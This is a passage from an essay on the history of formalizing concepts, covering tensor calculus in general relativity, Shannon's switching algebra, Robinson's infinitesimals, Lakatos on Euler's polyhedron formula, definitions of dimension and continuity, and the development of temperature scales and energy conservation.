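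Sauer (2013) shows in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* that Grossmann couldn't use the calculus without adapting it. Ricci and Levi-Civita had two kinds of tensor, which follow opposite rules when the coordinates change, but had never considered tensors that mix the two, which Grossmann added. He also showed Einstein how to derive from Riemann's measure of curvature a simpler tensor that might describe gravity. Ricci had published this tensor in 1904, but it isn't in his 1901 paper with Levi-Civita, and Grossmann may have found it himself.

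Einstein and Grossmann then gave up the new tensor. For weak gravity it should have reduced to a simple expression close to Newton's law, but it contained three extra terms, and the condition that removed them conflicted with what Einstein believed about fields that don't change over time. In 1913 the two published a theory with the wrong field equations. In November 1915 Einstein went back to another candidate that Grossmann had derived from the same tensor, and he reached the final theory that month, three years after they had the right mathematics in their notebook.

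Tensor calculus was available by 1901, but Einstein had little use for it before 1912, so most of the delay in applying it came before he had a problem that needed it. Once he had one, he and Grossmann seem to have found the calculus within months.

### Boole's algebra and switching circuits

George Boole published his algebra of logic in 1847, before the telephone was invented. By the 1930s, automatic telephone exchanges ran on networks of relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Engineers designed these networks largely by intuition until Shannon (1938) applied Boole's algebra to them in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*. The paper came from the master's thesis he submitted to MIT on August 10, 1937, according to History of Information.

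Shannon wrote 0 for a closed circuit, which lets current through, and 1 for an open one, which doesn't. X + Y stands for two switches in series and XY for two in parallel. X′ is a switch that is always in the opposite state to X. The rules are mostly those of ordinary algebra, except that 1 + 1 = 1, because two open switches in series still block the current.

One of Shannon's examples is a circuit with 13 contacts:

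W + W′(X + Y) + (X + Z)(S + W′ + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

If W is 1, the whole sum is 1 whatever the other terms are. The other terms therefore matter only when W is 0, and in them one can replace W by 0 and W′ by 1. The factor (S + 1 + Z) is always 1, which leaves:

W + X + Y + (X + Z)(Z′ + Y + S′V)

By the same argument, one can replace X and Y by 0 in the last product, which becomes Z(Z′ + S′V), or ZZ′ + ZS′V. Z and Z′ are never both 1, so ZZ′ is always 0. The result is:

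W + X + Y + ZS′V

This circuit has 6 contacts and does the same job. An engineer can use algebra to check that the two circuits are equivalent, without drawing either.

Akira Nakashima, an engineer at the Japanese company NEC, reached the same algebra without knowing about Boole. Yamada (2004), in *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan*, dates his first papers to 1934 and a design method he developed with Masao Hanzawa to 1936. Nakashima started from the practice of earlier designers, wrote A + B for contacts in series and A × B for contacts in parallel, and found that his symbols didn't obey ordinary arithmetic. He learned only several years later that the system was Boole's, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Boole's algebra had been available for about ninety years, but Nakashima, one of the people who formalized switching circuits, worked out the small amount of mathematics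 he needed without it.

In the Soviet Union, Viktor Shestakov wrote up an algebra of circuits in January 1935 but didn't publish it at the time. Stanković and Astola (2011) report in *Switching Theory in USSR* that he was developing a suggestion the physicist Paul Ehrenfest had made in a 1910 review of a book on the algebra of logic.

### Infinitesimals

Gottfried Leibniz's calculus used infinitely small numbers. To find the slope of y = x², he let x grow by an infinitesimal dx, divided the change in y by dx to get 2x + dx, and discarded the remaining dx. Critics asked how he could divide by dx as if it were something and then drop it as if it were nothing. In the eighteenth century, Jean d'Alembert called a state between something and nothing a chimera.

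By about 1870, Karl Weierstrass and others had made calculus rigorous without using infinitesimals. In their version, the slope is L if, for every positive ε, there is a positive δ such that the change in y divided by the change in x differs from L by less than ε whenever the change in x is smaller than δ in size and not 0. Infinitesimals still had no definition. Bertrand Russell later called them self-contradictory, and Rudolf Carnap dismissed them as empty words.

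Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous with model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a set of sentences true. His method depends on the compactness theorem, which says that if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then a single structure makes all of them true. *Automating the Derivation of Advanced Algorithms in Numerical Linear Algebra* (2026) gives the argument in a few lines. It starts with every first-order sentence that is true of the real numbers, then adds a new symbol δ, the sentence "δ is greater than 0" and, for each positive real number r, the sentence "δ is less than r". Any finite selection of these sentences mentions only finitely many values of r, so a small enough positive real number can serve as δ. By compactness, all the sentences hold together in some number system, where δ is positive but smaller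 than every positive real number.

The new numbers obey the same first-order laws as the real numbers, so we can divide by dx because it isn't 0. The quotient, 2x + dx, is infinitely close to exactly one real number, 2x. Robinson defined the slope as that real number, which replaced Leibniz's step of discarding dx with an exact rule.

Robinson had this idea in the fall of 1960 and published it in 1961. Kurt Gödel had proved the compactness theorem in 1930, and Anatoly Maltsev had extended it in 1936 to languages with enough symbols to name every real number. In 1934 Thoralf Skolem had described a version of arithmetic that contains infinitely large whole numbers. The tool was about 25 years old when Robinson applied it to an informal idea that was nearly 300 years old.

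Weierstrass had already made calculus rigorous without the missing tool. It may not have been essential for infinitesimals either. *Contemporary Infinitesimalist Theories of Continua* (2018) describes a rival system that Curt Schmieden and Detlef Laugwitz published in 1958. It uses sequences of ordinary numbers, so that 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... can serve as an infinitesimal. But two sequences such as 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... have a product of 0 although neither of them is 0, and many standard theorems need rewording. Laugwitz conceded that Robinson's system was much more powerful in modern research.

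In *A philosophical history of infinitesimals*, Kanovei, Katz and colleagues (2026) describe a theory that adds the word "standard" and three short axioms to ordinary set theory. One axiom provides a whole number that isn't standard. Another extends laws from standard objects to all objects, and the third assigns to each number that isn't infinitely large a unique standard number infinitely close to it. They argue that the axioms are so simple that the pioneers of a century ago might have found them. They may be right, but the pioneers would have wanted evidence that the axioms were safe. The published proof that the axioms imply nothing new about ordinary sets uses forcing, a method that Paul Cohen invented in 1963.

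### The delays compared

| Tool | Date | Formalization | Date | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebesgue's measure | 1902 | Kolmogorov's axioms | 1933 | 31 |
| Fréchet's integral on any set | 1915 | Kolmogorov's axioms | 1933 | 18 |
| Nikodym's theorem | 1930 | Kolmogorov's conditional probability | 1933 | 3 |
| Riemann's geometry | 1854 | General relativity | 1915 | 61 |
| Ricci and Levi-Civita's calculus | 1901 | General relativity | 1915 | 14 |
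| Boole's algebra | 1847 | Shannon's circuit algebra | 1937 | 90 |
| Compactness theorem, extended form | 1936 | Robinson's infinitesimals | 1961 | 25 |
| No recent tool | – | Turing's machine | 1936 | – |

The delays between tool and definition range from 3 to 90 years, and for probability and gravity they depend heavily on which tool one counts. Someone who knew in 1902 that the mathematics needed to formalize probability had begun to appear could not have predicted even the decade in which the axioms would follow.

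Nobody can write a formalization before the mathematics it uses exists, but a problem may have several possible formalizations that use different mathematics, so a missing tool may rule out only some of them. Wiener gave a rigorous account of random motion ten years before Kolmogorov's axioms, using a theory of integration that starts from averages instead of probabilities. If his approach had become standard, historians would now be dating the arrival of a different tool.

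The sign is also poor at separating successes from failures. Once a mathematical tool is published, it remains available to people working on any problem. In 1920, measure theory was as available to biologists trying to define life as it was to probabilists. If the sign means only that some suitable mathematics exists, it is probably present for most vague problems, including those that nobody formalizes, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It could be more informative if an observer had to name the tool in advance and explain what it would do.

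### Recognizing a tool in advance

People have occasionally recognized the right mathematical tool before a problem was formalized. Ehrenfest suggested using Boolean algebra for circuits about 25 years before anyone worked out how. But nobody has counted the similar suggestions that failed.

Knowing a mathematical tool well isn't enough to formalize a problem with it. Borel founded measure theory and saw that it applied to coin tossing, but in 1909 he gave an imperfect proof without it because he was unwilling to assume that probabilities add up over infinitely many events. Paul Lévy wrote in 1970 that he had thought of Kolmogorov's framework in the 1920s but hadn't considered so simple an idea worth publishing. Shafer and Vovk doubt this because Lévy's memoir claims that he was the first to think of nearly everything in probability.

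Grossmann had an easier task than Borel because Einstein could tell him what the mathematics had to do. In 1955 Einstein recalled asking whether there were equations for the coefficients g that keep their form under all changes of coordinates. A geometer could search the existing literature for an answer to that question. Sauer suspects that the recollection is too neat and that Grossmann helped work out what kind of object the coefficients were, so part of the formalizing may have come before the search.

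A precise requirement doesn't always lead to a tool, however. In 1908 the mathematician Felix Klein wrote that the first task for any theory of infinitesimals would be to prove the mean value theorem, by which f(x + h) − f(x) equals h times the slope of f somewhere between x and x + h. He thought this might be possible but said nobody had achieved a positive result. Robinson's system meets Klein's requirement, since the theorem carries over to infinitesimal h along with the other first-order laws. Klein had identified the right requirement half a century earlier, but the logic Robinson used did not yet exist, and the requirement gave no indication of how to develop it.

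## Examples and counterexamples that came before a definition

People can collect examples of a concept and argue about the awkward ones before they can define it. The best-known history of such an argument concerns polyhedra, solids with flat faces and straight edges. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that the numbers of vertices (corners), edges and faces of a polyhedron seem to satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler checked prisms, pyramids and other solids, and in 1751 proposed a proof.

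### Euler's formula and its counterexamples

The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, tells the rest of the story as a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in footnotes. The teacher presents a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. It is now enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
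2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one vertex, two edges and one face, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Removing one face of a cube leaves vertices minus edges plus faces at 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Drawing a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces adds five edges and five faces, so the total is still 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

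Simon Lhuilier published two counterexamples to Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, in 1812–13. He got the first from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals had other crystals inside them. A cube with a cubical hollow inside has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a solid cube, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The second was a picture frame whose four sides meet at diagonal joints, for which V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

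Other solids also violate Euler's formula, vertices − edges + faces = 2. In 1832 Johann Hessel described two tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) joined along an edge, for which the total is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. In 1619, more than a century before Euler's conjecture, Johannes Kepler had drawn a spiky solid with twelve star-shaped faces that he called the urchin. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that it doesn't satisfy the formula, since 12 − 30 + 12 = −6.

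### Responses to a counterexample

The simplest response, which Lakatos calls surrender, is to give up the conjecture. *Monster-barring* keeps it by redefining the concept to exclude the counterexample. In 1890 Ernest de Jonquières rejected the hollow cube because a point can't move continuously over its entire surface. He rejected the picture frame because any plane through a point in its tunnel cuts the frame in two separate polygons. Richard Baltzer had gone further in 1860 and proposed finding another name for solids that don't satisfy the formula. If only solids that satisfy the formula count as polyhedra, the formula is true by definition and no longer provides any information about solids.

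*Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (Werndl, 2009) distinguishes monster-barring from *exception-barring*, in which mathematicians accept the counterexample as genuine and limit the conjecture to a safer class. For example, they could claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This claim is true but too narrow, because an L-shaped block is not convex and still satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

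*Monster-adjustment* reinterprets the counterexample. Each star-shaped face of Kepler's urchin appears as five separate triangles, and if these triangles are counted as the faces, then vertices minus edges plus faces is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2.

All these responses ignore the proof. *Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the picture frame both fail at Cauchy's first step, because neither will stretch flat after a face is removed. His second step fails for a ring-shaped face, because a line drawn from its inner to its outer boundary doesn't divide it. In the improved theorem, V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron that will stretch flat after a face is removed and has no ring-shaped faces.

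Checking only whether the formula held might never have revealed the second condition. A picture frame without diagonal joints has a ring-shaped front and back, but it still satisfies the formula (16 − 24 + 10 = 2), only because the effects of the tunnel and the ring-shaped faces cancel.

Werndl agrees with Lakatos that lemma-incorporation is the best way to deal with counterexamples, because the other ways don't establish whether the conjecture is true of the remaining cases. Lakatos calls a definition *proof-generated* if mathematicians adopt it because they need it to prove a particular conjecture.

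### How topology settled the matter

Starting in 1895, Henri Poincaré used topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, to develop an account of surfaces that gives the correct total for each of the earlier counterexamples. It uses three numbers: b₀ counts the separate pieces of a surface, b₁ counts the independent loops that don't enclose a patch of it, and b₂ counts the independent closed surfaces it contains. A picture frame, for example, has b₁ = 2 because one loop can run around the hole and another around one of the wooden sides.

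| Surface | V − E + F | b₀ − b₁ + b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 − 0 + 2 = 4 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 − 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Kepler's urchin, with stars as faces | 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 | 1 − 8 + 1 = −6 |

We can see why the columns agree by building a surface from V separate points, adding its E edges one at a time and then its F faces, none of them ring-shaped. Each edge either joins two pieces or closes a new loop. If p edges join pieces, then b₀ = V − p and there are E − p loops. Each face either fills in a loop or completes a closed surface. If q faces fill in loops, then b₁ = E − p − q and b₂ = F − q. The p and q cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which leaves V − E + F.

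The examples led to a lasting definition, but of a different concept from the one in dispute. Mathematicians had argued about what a polyhedron is, and Poincaré's numbers made precise what it means for a surface to have a hole. It no longer mattered much whether the picture frame counted as a polyhedron.

### Dimension

According to Johnson's *The Problem of the Invariance of Dimension*, Bernard Bolzano proposed tentative definitions of dimension early in the nineteenth century, but most geometers felt no need for one. They took the dimension of a figure to be the number of coordinates needed to specify a point in it. In January 1874 Georg Cantor asked Richard Dedekind whether the points of a square could be matched one-to-one with those of a line segment. A friend in Berlin told Cantor that the question was absurd because the answer was obviously no.

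In June 1877 Cantor sent Dedekind a proof that the points of a square can be matched one-to-one with the points of a line segment. He wrote the coordinates of a point in the square as decimals, x = 0.abc... and y = 0.ABC..., and matched the point with 0.aAbBcC... on the line. Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.1000... and 0.0999..., so Cantor allowed only the form ending in 9s. Dedekind replied two days later that this left some points on the line without a partner. For example, 0.12010101... would need x = 0.1000..., which Cantor had excluded.

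Cantor repaired the proof by a much more complicated method. Johnson gives an easy repair, which attaches each run of zeros to the next nonzero digit and interleaves these blocks instead of single digits.

Dedekind accepted the new proof but not Cantor's suggestion that it undermined the usual idea of dimension. Gouvêa recounts in *Was Cantor Surprised?* that Dedekind noticed the matching is so discontinuous that neighboring points of one figure end up scattered over the other. He conjectured that any one-to-one matching between figures of different dimensions must be discontinuous.

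In 1890 Giuseppe Peano found a continuous curve that passes through every point of a square. Such a curve can be built by dividing the square into nine smaller squares and a line segment into nine equal parts, then matching the parts to the squares in an order in which each square shares a side with the next. The same step is repeated within each smaller square, without end. The resulting curve passes through some points more than once.

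Cantor's one-to-one matching between a line and a square is not continuous, and Peano's continuous curve passes through some points of the square more than once. Requiring only one of these properties therefore doesn't distinguish a line from a square, which left Dedekind's proposal to require both. L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1910 that no matching between spaces of different dimensions is both one-to-one and continuous in both directions. The examples had been available for twenty years by then, and Johnson attributes the delay to a lack of tools, since topology was young.

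There was still no general definition of dimension. Poincaré had suggested in 1903 that a space has one more dimension than whatever is needed to cut it apart. Points cut a line, curves cut a surface, and surfaces cut a solid. But removing a single point separates two solid cones that touch only at their tips, so a careless version of this definition would make them one-dimensional.

Brouwer's 1913 definition avoids this problem. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension theory* gives it in two steps:

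- The empty set has dimension −1.
- A space has dimension at most n + 1 if, between any two closed sets in it that don't meet, there is a partition of dimension at most n.

A partition between A and B is a closed set whose removal leaves two separate open parts, one containing A and the other containing B. Two closed sets can lie inside the same cone, and separating them then requires a surface, so the pair of cones is three-dimensional.

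In the early 1920s Pavel Urysohn and Karl Menger independently reached a similar definition, in which one of the two sets is a single point. Henri Lebesgue took a different approach, covering a space with small overlapping pieces. In a brick wall with staggered rows, for example, no more than three bricks meet at any point of the wall's face, and no arrangement of small enough pieces can reduce three to two. The dimension is one less than this minimum of three, so the face is two-dimensional.

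All three definitions of dimension agree for every set of points in ordinary space of any number of dimensions, and for many other spaces, but not for all. Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists one compact space, found by Lunts and Lokutsievskii, where Lebesgue's definition gives a different dimension from Urysohn and Menger's, and another, found by Filippov, where Urysohn and Menger's gives a different dimension from Brouwer's. These examples didn't help anyone find the definitions, because nobody could have looked for them until the definitions existed.

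### Continuity

In 1817 Bolzano defined a function f as continuous at x if the difference between f(x + ω) and f(x) becomes smaller than any given quantity once ω is small enough. On a rival account, a continuous function can't get from one value to another without taking every value in between. The two accounts differ on the function f(x) = sin(1/x), with f(0) = 0. Near 0 it swings between −1 and 1 infinitely often, so it never skips a value, but it isn't continuous at 0 by Bolzano's definition.

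Counterexamples also led to the definition of *uniform* convergence. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. The corresponding claim for sequences fails for x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1. The limit is 0 for every x below 1, but it jumps to 1 at x = 1. The powers shrink at very different speeds depending on x. The first power below 0.01 is the seventh for x = 0.5 and the 459th for x = 0.99. Uniform convergence requires that, for any margin of error, there is one point in the sequence after which every term is within that margin of the limit for every x. Cauchy's claim is true with this condition, and Werndl uses uniform convergence as an example of a proof-generated definition.

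Many mathematicians also expected a continuous curve to have a slope at nearly every point. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a function that is continuous everywhere but has no slope at any point. One version adds the waves cos(13ⁿπx)/2ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the sum converges uniformly and is continuous. But each wave is 6.5 times as steep as the one before, so zooming in on the curve never makes it look straight.

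Weierstrass's continuous but nowhere differentiable function came 55 years after Bolzano's definition of continuity, and Weierstrass needed an exact definition to prove that his function was continuous. The function helped to show what mathematicians had already defined, so it came too late to be a sign that continuity was ready to be formalized.

### Objections to Lakatos

Lakatos describes his dialogue as "rationally reconstructed or 'distilled' history", and the dates in his footnotes show how much he rearranged. In the classroom, a pupil answers the hollow cube (1812) by redefining polyhedra as surfaces (1890), another pupil replies with the joined tetrahedra (1832), and a third definition (1865) excludes those. The exchange is therefore not evidence about how quickly definitions follow counterexamples.

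Another objection is that Euler may never have made the claim that the monsters refute. *Looking backward* (2017) takes his phrase "solid enclosed by plane surfaces" to mean a convex polyhedron, and the formula is true of those. If this is right, Lhuilier found the limits of a theorem but didn't refute it. The later dispute was still real, because de Jonquières insisted in 1890 that the formula applied to "all sorts of polyhedra".

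Werndl doubts that Lakatos's pattern is general. She studied the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory, which deals with the long-run behavior of changing systems, and found that only one, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, was proof-generated. It extends Shannon's measure of information to such systems, and Andrei Kolmogorov needed it to prove that some systems were different when existing tests couldn't distinguish them. Mathematicians justified the other definitions by their fit with an informal idea of randomness, their equivalence to a condition already thought important, or their economy. Werndl chose this field partly because it seemed not to fit Lakatos's pattern, but it does show that a subject can acquire lasting definitions without a long dispute over counterexamples.

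### What makes a stock of examples useful

Agreement on clear cases is the easiest feature to measure, since one can ask people separately to classify a list of cases and then compare their answers. But it is probably a weak sign that a problem is ready to be formalized. People agreed that a cube is a polyhedron and that a square has two dimensions before those terms were precisely defined. They also agree that a dog is alive and a brick isn't, yet life still has no accepted definition.

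Cases that separate rival definitions look more promising. Checking more pyramids would not have taught Euler anything about holes. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tested a similar idea with an AI system that looks for formulas in data about surfaces. One part of the system proposes statements, another chooses which surfaces the first receives data on, and a theorem prover checks the results. The researchers never supplied V − E + F or the numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂.

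When the full system had only spheres and tori (surfaces with one hole, like the picture frame) to study, it used b₁ in 5.7% of its statements. That share fell to 3.2% without the reward for provable statements, and the formula search on its own never found b₁ in 750 statements. Adding the Klein bottle, a one-sided closed surface, made the system use b₀, b₁ and b₂ much more often. The researchers think this happened because a Klein bottle is in one piece, like a sphere, but has b₂ = 0, so b₂ varies while b₀ stays fixed. Adding pairs of separate surfaces, for which b₀ and b₂ rise together, brought no comparable increase. However, the researchers changed the facts the prover could assume, which may account for some of the difference. They also chose the system's basic quantities knowing what it had to find.

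Cases that separate rival definitions can't be enough to show that a problem is ready to be formalized, because viruses separate rival definitions of life. They may not help because biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. In 1877, by contrast, nobody doubted that a square has more dimensions than a line, so Cantor's matching of their points could count against a definition of dimension. The most useful cases are probably those where people agree on the answer but the definitions give different ones. Researchers could look for such cases during the work by collecting people's verdicts before showing them the definitions, but only once at least two definitions exist. Cantor came close to doing this when he asked his colleagues about the square and the line.

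It is harder to tell whether new cases have stopped causing surprise. Euler's formula caused little trouble for almost sixty years, although Kepler's urchin was in print the whole time. Mathematicians also forgot counterexamples. Lakatos notes that Grunert didn't know of Lhuilier's picture frame 14 years after its publication, nor did Poinsot after 45. Reports of surprise can also mislead. Gouvêa argues from the letters that Cantor was sure of his theorem and worried about the proof when he wrote to Dedekind, "I see it, but I don't believe it", a remark famous as an expression of astonishment at the theorem.

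A long period without new counterexamples is better evidence if people spent it trying to break the definition. An observer could fix a definition, invite skeptics to supply difficult cases, and record how many force a change. Kleene carried out an informal version of this test when he looked for a calculable function that wasn't λ-definable. His failure to find one persuaded him but not Gödel.

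## Agreement between rival informal accounts: temperature and energy

People who explain a concept differently sometimes give the same answers about particular cases. This may mean that they have the same thing in mind, even though no one can define it yet. In the first half of the nineteenth century, the dominant theory held that heat was a fluid called caloric, while a minority thought it was a motion of particles. Neither side could give a lasting definition of temperature or energy, but physicists had both by the mid-1850s.

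### Thermometers that disagreed

One can make a thermometer by marking the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then dividing the space between into equal degrees. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, compares three thermometers of this kind. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Finding out which is right requires knowing how a liquid's volume depends on temperature, and measuring that requires a thermometer one already trusts.

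In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circle by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He thought the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale from 0 to 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury.

De Luc's argument assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. Proponents of two rival caloric theories rejected this assumption. John Dalton thought that such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy thought they were colder. If Haüy was right, the mercury reading of 38.6 might have been exactly correct.

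### Regnault's test of comparability

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a way to rank thermometers without settling what heat is. He tested whether thermometers of the same kind still agreed when he varied details of their construction. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, they can't both be showing its temperature, whatever temperature is. Regnault called instruments that pass this test *comparable*.

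Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed with one another. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. The type of glass affects the reading because glass also expands when heated, by about a seventh as much as mercury. It matters much less in an air thermometer, because air expands more than a hundred times as much as glass. Regnault filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340°C. But a thermometer filled with sulfur dioxide differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 321°C.

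The test assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time, so Dalton and Haüy could both have accepted the results. But as Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals. If we replaced every reading t on every air thermometer with t²/100, 0 and 100 would stay the same, 50 would become 25, and the thermometers would still agree closely with one another. Comparability therefore can't determine which of these scales has equal degrees. Two kinds of thermometer could also both pass the test and still disagree with each other.

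Agreement between different kinds of instrument can be weak evidence too. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, as NYU quotes him, judges that each of these other methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

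### Thomson's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked in Regnault's laboratory as a young man. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he called the air thermometer entirely adequate in practice but objected that its scale still depended on the properties of a particular substance. He found an alternative in Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines.

Carnot compared an engine to a waterwheel, with heat doing work as it falls from a hot body to a cold one and none of the heat being lost. He argued that no engine can do better than a reversible one, which could run backwards and return the heat by using up the same amount of work. The work from a reversible engine therefore depends only on the amount of heat and the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air. This led Thomson to define degrees so that a unit of heat falling through any one of them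 does the same amount of work. With 0 and 100 in their usual places, 200 on the air thermometer became about 180 on his scale.

Carnot was wrong that no heat is lost when an engine does work. James Joule, a brewer in Manchester, had argued that heat and work can be converted into each other, and Thomson mentioned this in a footnote while calling the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible". Thomson had changed his mind by 1851. He observed that William Rankine and Rudolf Clausius had reasoned much as Carnot did but from a contrary axiom, and Carnot's conclusion about reversible engines still held.

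Thomson's definition of 1854 uses the heat Q₁ that a reversible engine takes in at temperature T₁ and the heat Q₂ that it gives out at temperature T₂:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Suppose a reversible engine takes 1,366 units of heat from boiling water and gives 1,000 units to melting ice, converting the other 366 into work. The temperature of boiling water is then 1.366 times that of melting ice. If we keep 100 degrees between them, melting ice must be at 100/0.366, or about 273, and boiling water at about 373. If another reversible engine takes 1,366 units from boiling water and gives 1,183 to a bath of unknown temperature, the bath is at 373 × 1,183/1,366, or about 323, which is 50 degrees above melting ice. We could measure the heat without a thermometer, by how much ice it melts.

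Neither of Thomson's definitions depends on a particular substance, but they give different scales. On the 1854 scale, a unit of heat falling through one degree near temperature T does work proportional to 1/T. The 1848 scale is therefore in effect a logarithm of the 1854 scale, and absolute zero lies infinitely far down it. Quotations in the chapter on absolute temperature in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* show that Thomson preferred the 1854 scale partly because it almost matched the air thermometer.

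He and Joule measured the remaining difference by forcing gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep its temperature, and a thermometer filled with it would give absolute temperature exactly, but real gases cool slightly. They calculated from this cooling that the air thermometer was wrong by at most about 0.04 degrees between 0 and 100°C, and by about 0.4 degrees at 300°C.

Thomson had chosen his definition with the air thermometer in view, so the match is partly by design, but that didn't guarantee that such a simple rule would fit so closely over 300 degrees. Pierre-Simon Laplace had also favored the air thermometer, in 1821, for reasons that assumed caloric exists. In his theory, a gas's pressure is proportional to ρ²c² and its temperature to ρc², where ρ is its density and c the caloric in each molecule. Pressure is then proportional to density times temperature, so at constant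 pressure the volume of air is proportional to its temperature. Laplace's theory was false, and Regnault avoided such theories altogether, yet both chose the instrument that the 1854 definition would support. Regnault published his evidence seven years before that definition, so in this case the agreement was a sign that appeared before the concept was formalized.

### Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy

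In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn asked why so many people had come close to the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. He counted twelve, whom Kipnis (2014), in *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, lists as Kuhn grouped them:

- Robert Mayer, Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz announced a general principle of conservation between 1842 and 1847 and applied it quantitatively.
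- Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave Hirn concluded that heat and work are interchangeable at a fixed rate, and calculated the rate.
- Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus von Liebig described a single "force" that can appear as heat, electricity or motion but can't be created or destroyed.

Carnot reached his conclusion in private notes before 1832, and Hirn reached his in 1854. Bowler and Morus (2020) therefore describe the discovery as spread over about thirty years.

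Kuhn attributed the timing to three factors. Researchers had learned of many processes that convert one kind of effect into another, such as the chemical reactions that produce electric current in batteries. Many of the researchers were concerned with engines. And some had absorbed *Naturphilosophie*, a German school of thought whose followers saw one indestructible force behind all of nature.

According to *Employment Before Formulation* (Katzir, 2019), later historians rejected two of the three explanations. P. M. Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so this knowledge can't explain why the principle appeared in the 1840s. Kenneth Caneva and others found no important contributor with a real connection to *Naturphilosophie*. Most historians still accept the third explanation, the concern with engines, which is a form of practical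 demand, although it didn't influence Helmholtz.

### Agreement on words and agreement on cases

Kuhn admitted that his twelve had different ideas, which is why he called them "pioneers" instead of discoverers. In 1970 Yehuda Elkana turned this into an objection, arguing that the researchers had worked on different problems and got different results, which people only later described as one discovery. In his account, the British wanted to know how efficiently one mechanical power could be converted into another, which led them to show that heat is a kind of motion, while most of the Germans were concerned with the source of animals' body heat and with philosophical questions about what nature conserves. Kragh (2009), in *Conservation and controversy*, agrees that it takes hindsight to see that even Mayer and Joule had found the same thing.

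Colding is the clearest example. He told the Royal Danish Academy in 1856 that the forces of nature are imperishable, which resembles conservation of energy except that he counted thought among the forces. He believed that intellectual activity grows at the expense of heat, electricity and mechanical work, so the total of those three must be continually declining. He and Helmholtz therefore disagreed about whether the total energy of the physical world stays constant. Colding's teacher Hans Christian Ørsted also spoke of forces that take different forms, but Caneva argues that Ørsted meant something else.

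Researchers also agreed on cases without agreeing on words. Katzir found that between the 1810s and the 1840s they called the conserved quantity living force, action, motion, motive power, force, power or energy, and often defined it only vaguely. They still used it to obtain correct new results. For example, researchers disputed whether a battery gets its power from chemical reactions or merely from the contact of two metals. Without a definition of energy, Peter Roget and later Faraday correctly argued that contact alone can't be the source, because the current would then do work without using anything up.

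Elkana seems to be right that the pioneers had different concepts, but that matters less for predicting whether a problem is ready to be formalized than for giving credit. As Colding's example suggests, people can share a slogan and still disagree about every difficult case. If people with different concepts still give the same answers about particular cases, a definition has fixed answers to match. An observer should therefore ignore the vocabulary and ask each person what will happen in a particular experiment.

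### Separate evidence and shared sources

The pioneers agreed most precisely on the *mechanical equivalent of heat*, the conversion rate between work and heat. It can be expressed as the number of meters water would have to fall for the work to warm it by 1°C.

| Person | Date | Meters | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot | before 1832 | 370 | unpublished notes |
| Mayer | 1842 | 365 | properties of gases |
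| Joule | 1843 | 460 | heat from electric currents |
| Holtzmann | 1845 | 374 | properties of gases |
| Colding | 1847 | about 377 | friction |
| Later accepted value | – | 427 | – |

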